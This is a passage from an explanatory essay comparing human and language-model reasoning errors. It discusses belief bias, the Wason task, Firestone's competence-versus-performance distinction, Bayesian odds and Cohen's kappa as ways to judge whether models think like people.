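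### Errors that models and people share

Lampinen and colleagues compared people and models on logic problems where the right answer sometimes conflicts with common belief. In one problem, the premises are that all students read and that some people who read also write essays, and the conclusion is that some students write essays. The argument is invalid, because the readers who write essays might not be students, but many people accept it because the conclusion is true. They are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form when the conclusion is that some students are professors.

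People and all the models did better when the logical answer was also the believable one. Models also tended to fail on the same individual arguments as people and were less confident about problems that took people longer to answer. This is better evidence of similarity than equal accuracy would be, because two systems can get the same number of questions wrong without missing the same ones.

The similarity did not hold on the Wason task. People and models had to choose exactly two of the four cards, so random guessing would succeed one time in six. People did no better than chance overall, and large models generally did better than people. In their wrong answers, people often chose the two cards that the rule mentions, while models more often included the card that the rule doesn't apply to, such as the F.

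These experiments can't show why the shared errors occur, but two possible explanations don't require a model to work like a brain. Models may copy mistakes from text that people wrote, as they may have done on Modus Tollens. Or, because most statements in their training text are believable, they may learn to favour believable statements, a habit that also helps people in daily life.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, found less similarity between model and human errors. They gave seven models 12 classic problems on which people show known biases, and repeated each problem ten times per model. GPT-4 gave the typical human wrong answer 4% of the time and some other wrong answer 15% of the time. Most of the other models also made mostly errors that were unlike the human ones. Some of these errors came from small models,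 which may have been at the same stage as GPT-3-babbage, before human-like errors appear. The researchers also counted sound reasoning followed by a wrong final answer as unlike human error, although people sometimes make that slip too.

The researchers call the models' inconsistency across the ten tries a clear difference from people. But psychologists usually ask each person such a question only once, as the car-wash poll did, so we can't tell from those results whether people would be inconsistent too.

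Newer models still show some human-like biases. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did significantly better than people on a version of the Wason task in every condition except ChatGPT in Russian. But on questions about how common certain words are, they showed signs of the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

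### What would a fair test look like?

The third step, that models can't do the easy task, depends on the test. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, separates competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't expect them to fall, but this may only reflect poor control of their hands. In experiments, babies stared longer at objects that seemed to float without support than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they did expect unsupported objects to fall.

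Firestone proposes making comparisons between people and machines fairer by giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or adapting the task to each. Researchers took the second approach to some seemingly bizarre errors by early image-recognition networks, which confidently labelled certain patterns of visual noise as a "crossword puzzle". The networks had to choose from a limited list of labels, so they couldn't answer that an image looked a bit like a crossword but wasn't one. When people had to choose from the same list, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

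Some differences between people and AI remain even when the comparison seems fair. Nine image-recognition networks performed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network wasn't significantly above chance after a million. Firestone found no unfair condition that would explain this, but he limits his conclusion to networks of that type. Current models that take both images and text are built differently, so the result doesn't carry over to them.

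In ActiveVision, tools for cropping and measuring the pictures raised Claude Fable 5's score from 3.5% to 50.6%. So much of its original gap to people probably came from lacking such tools, though a large gap remained even with them.

It's debatable whether tools make this test fairer. They could replace eye movements, which people use without thinking, or they could be outside help that hides a missing ability. It would help to test people under the model's limits, by showing them each picture briefly and then letting them work only from memory and written notes. If their scores fell to the model's level, the difference would be mainly in access to the picture, but if they still solved most items, it would be in a more basic ability.

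Errors that look like a basic difference from human vision can also come from what a network needed to learn in training. Firestone describes networks that classified a cat with elephant skin as an elephant because their training had let them rely on texture instead of shape. When researchers trained a network on pictures in which texture was useless, it relied on shape.

### What each conclusion would need

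Failures on easy tasks don't prove that models reach their answers differently from people. The strict form of the argument is valid, but it relies on too strong a premise, that models wouldn't fail easy tasks if they reached their answers as people do. Firestone points out that a small child would almost certainly score badly on a test of how brain-like a system's behaviour is, despite having a human brain.

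Success on every easy task wouldn't show that a model thinks like a person, either. A calculator never gets 7 × 8 wrong, but it doesn't do arithmetic as a person does. Models that stopped failing easy tasks altogether might have learned to think like people, or they might have learned other methods that work just as well.

Lasting failures can still be evidence of a difference. How strong it is depends on how likely the failures would be in each case:

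new odds of a difference = old odds × P(failures if different) / P(failures if similar)

Suppose the failures are 90% likely if models work differently from people, and 60% likely if they work similarly but have had too little practice with pictures. Someone who began with even odds should then put the chance that models work differently at 60%. If the failures persisted after practice and on fair tests, they would be much less likely in a system that works as people do. If that likelihood were 10% instead of 60%, the chance that models work differently would rise to 90%.

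Anyone drawing this conclusion also has to specify the kind of difference. Models plainly differ from people in some ways, since they receive tokens and run on computer chips. The interesting question is whether they use similar strategies, for example whether they find mugs one at a time and keep count.

To support the claim that they do, testers would have to show that models and people miss the same questions more often than chance predicts. One common measure is Cohen's kappa:

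κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a person and a model each get 90% of the questions right, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them by chance. If they actually match on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. It would be sensible to compare this with the κ between two people.

Shared errors could still come from copying human text. Lampinen and colleagues suggest changing the training data, for example by limiting it to about as much language as a person encounters, to see whether the same biases appear. If they did, it would be harder to attribute the similarity to models having seen an enormous number of human mistakes.

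A claim that models fail for reasons unlike human ones needs reliable evidence about those reasons. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), people and models checked another model's judgements of answers in eleven languages. They agreed closely on whether answers were right, with kappas of 0.85 to 0.93, but much less on why answers were wrong, with kappas of 0.05 to 0.35. Some apparent reasoning errors occurred because two of the translated questions lacked an essential clause. Mitchell argues, according to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. Without better methods, a strange wrong answer is weak evidence about how a model reached it.
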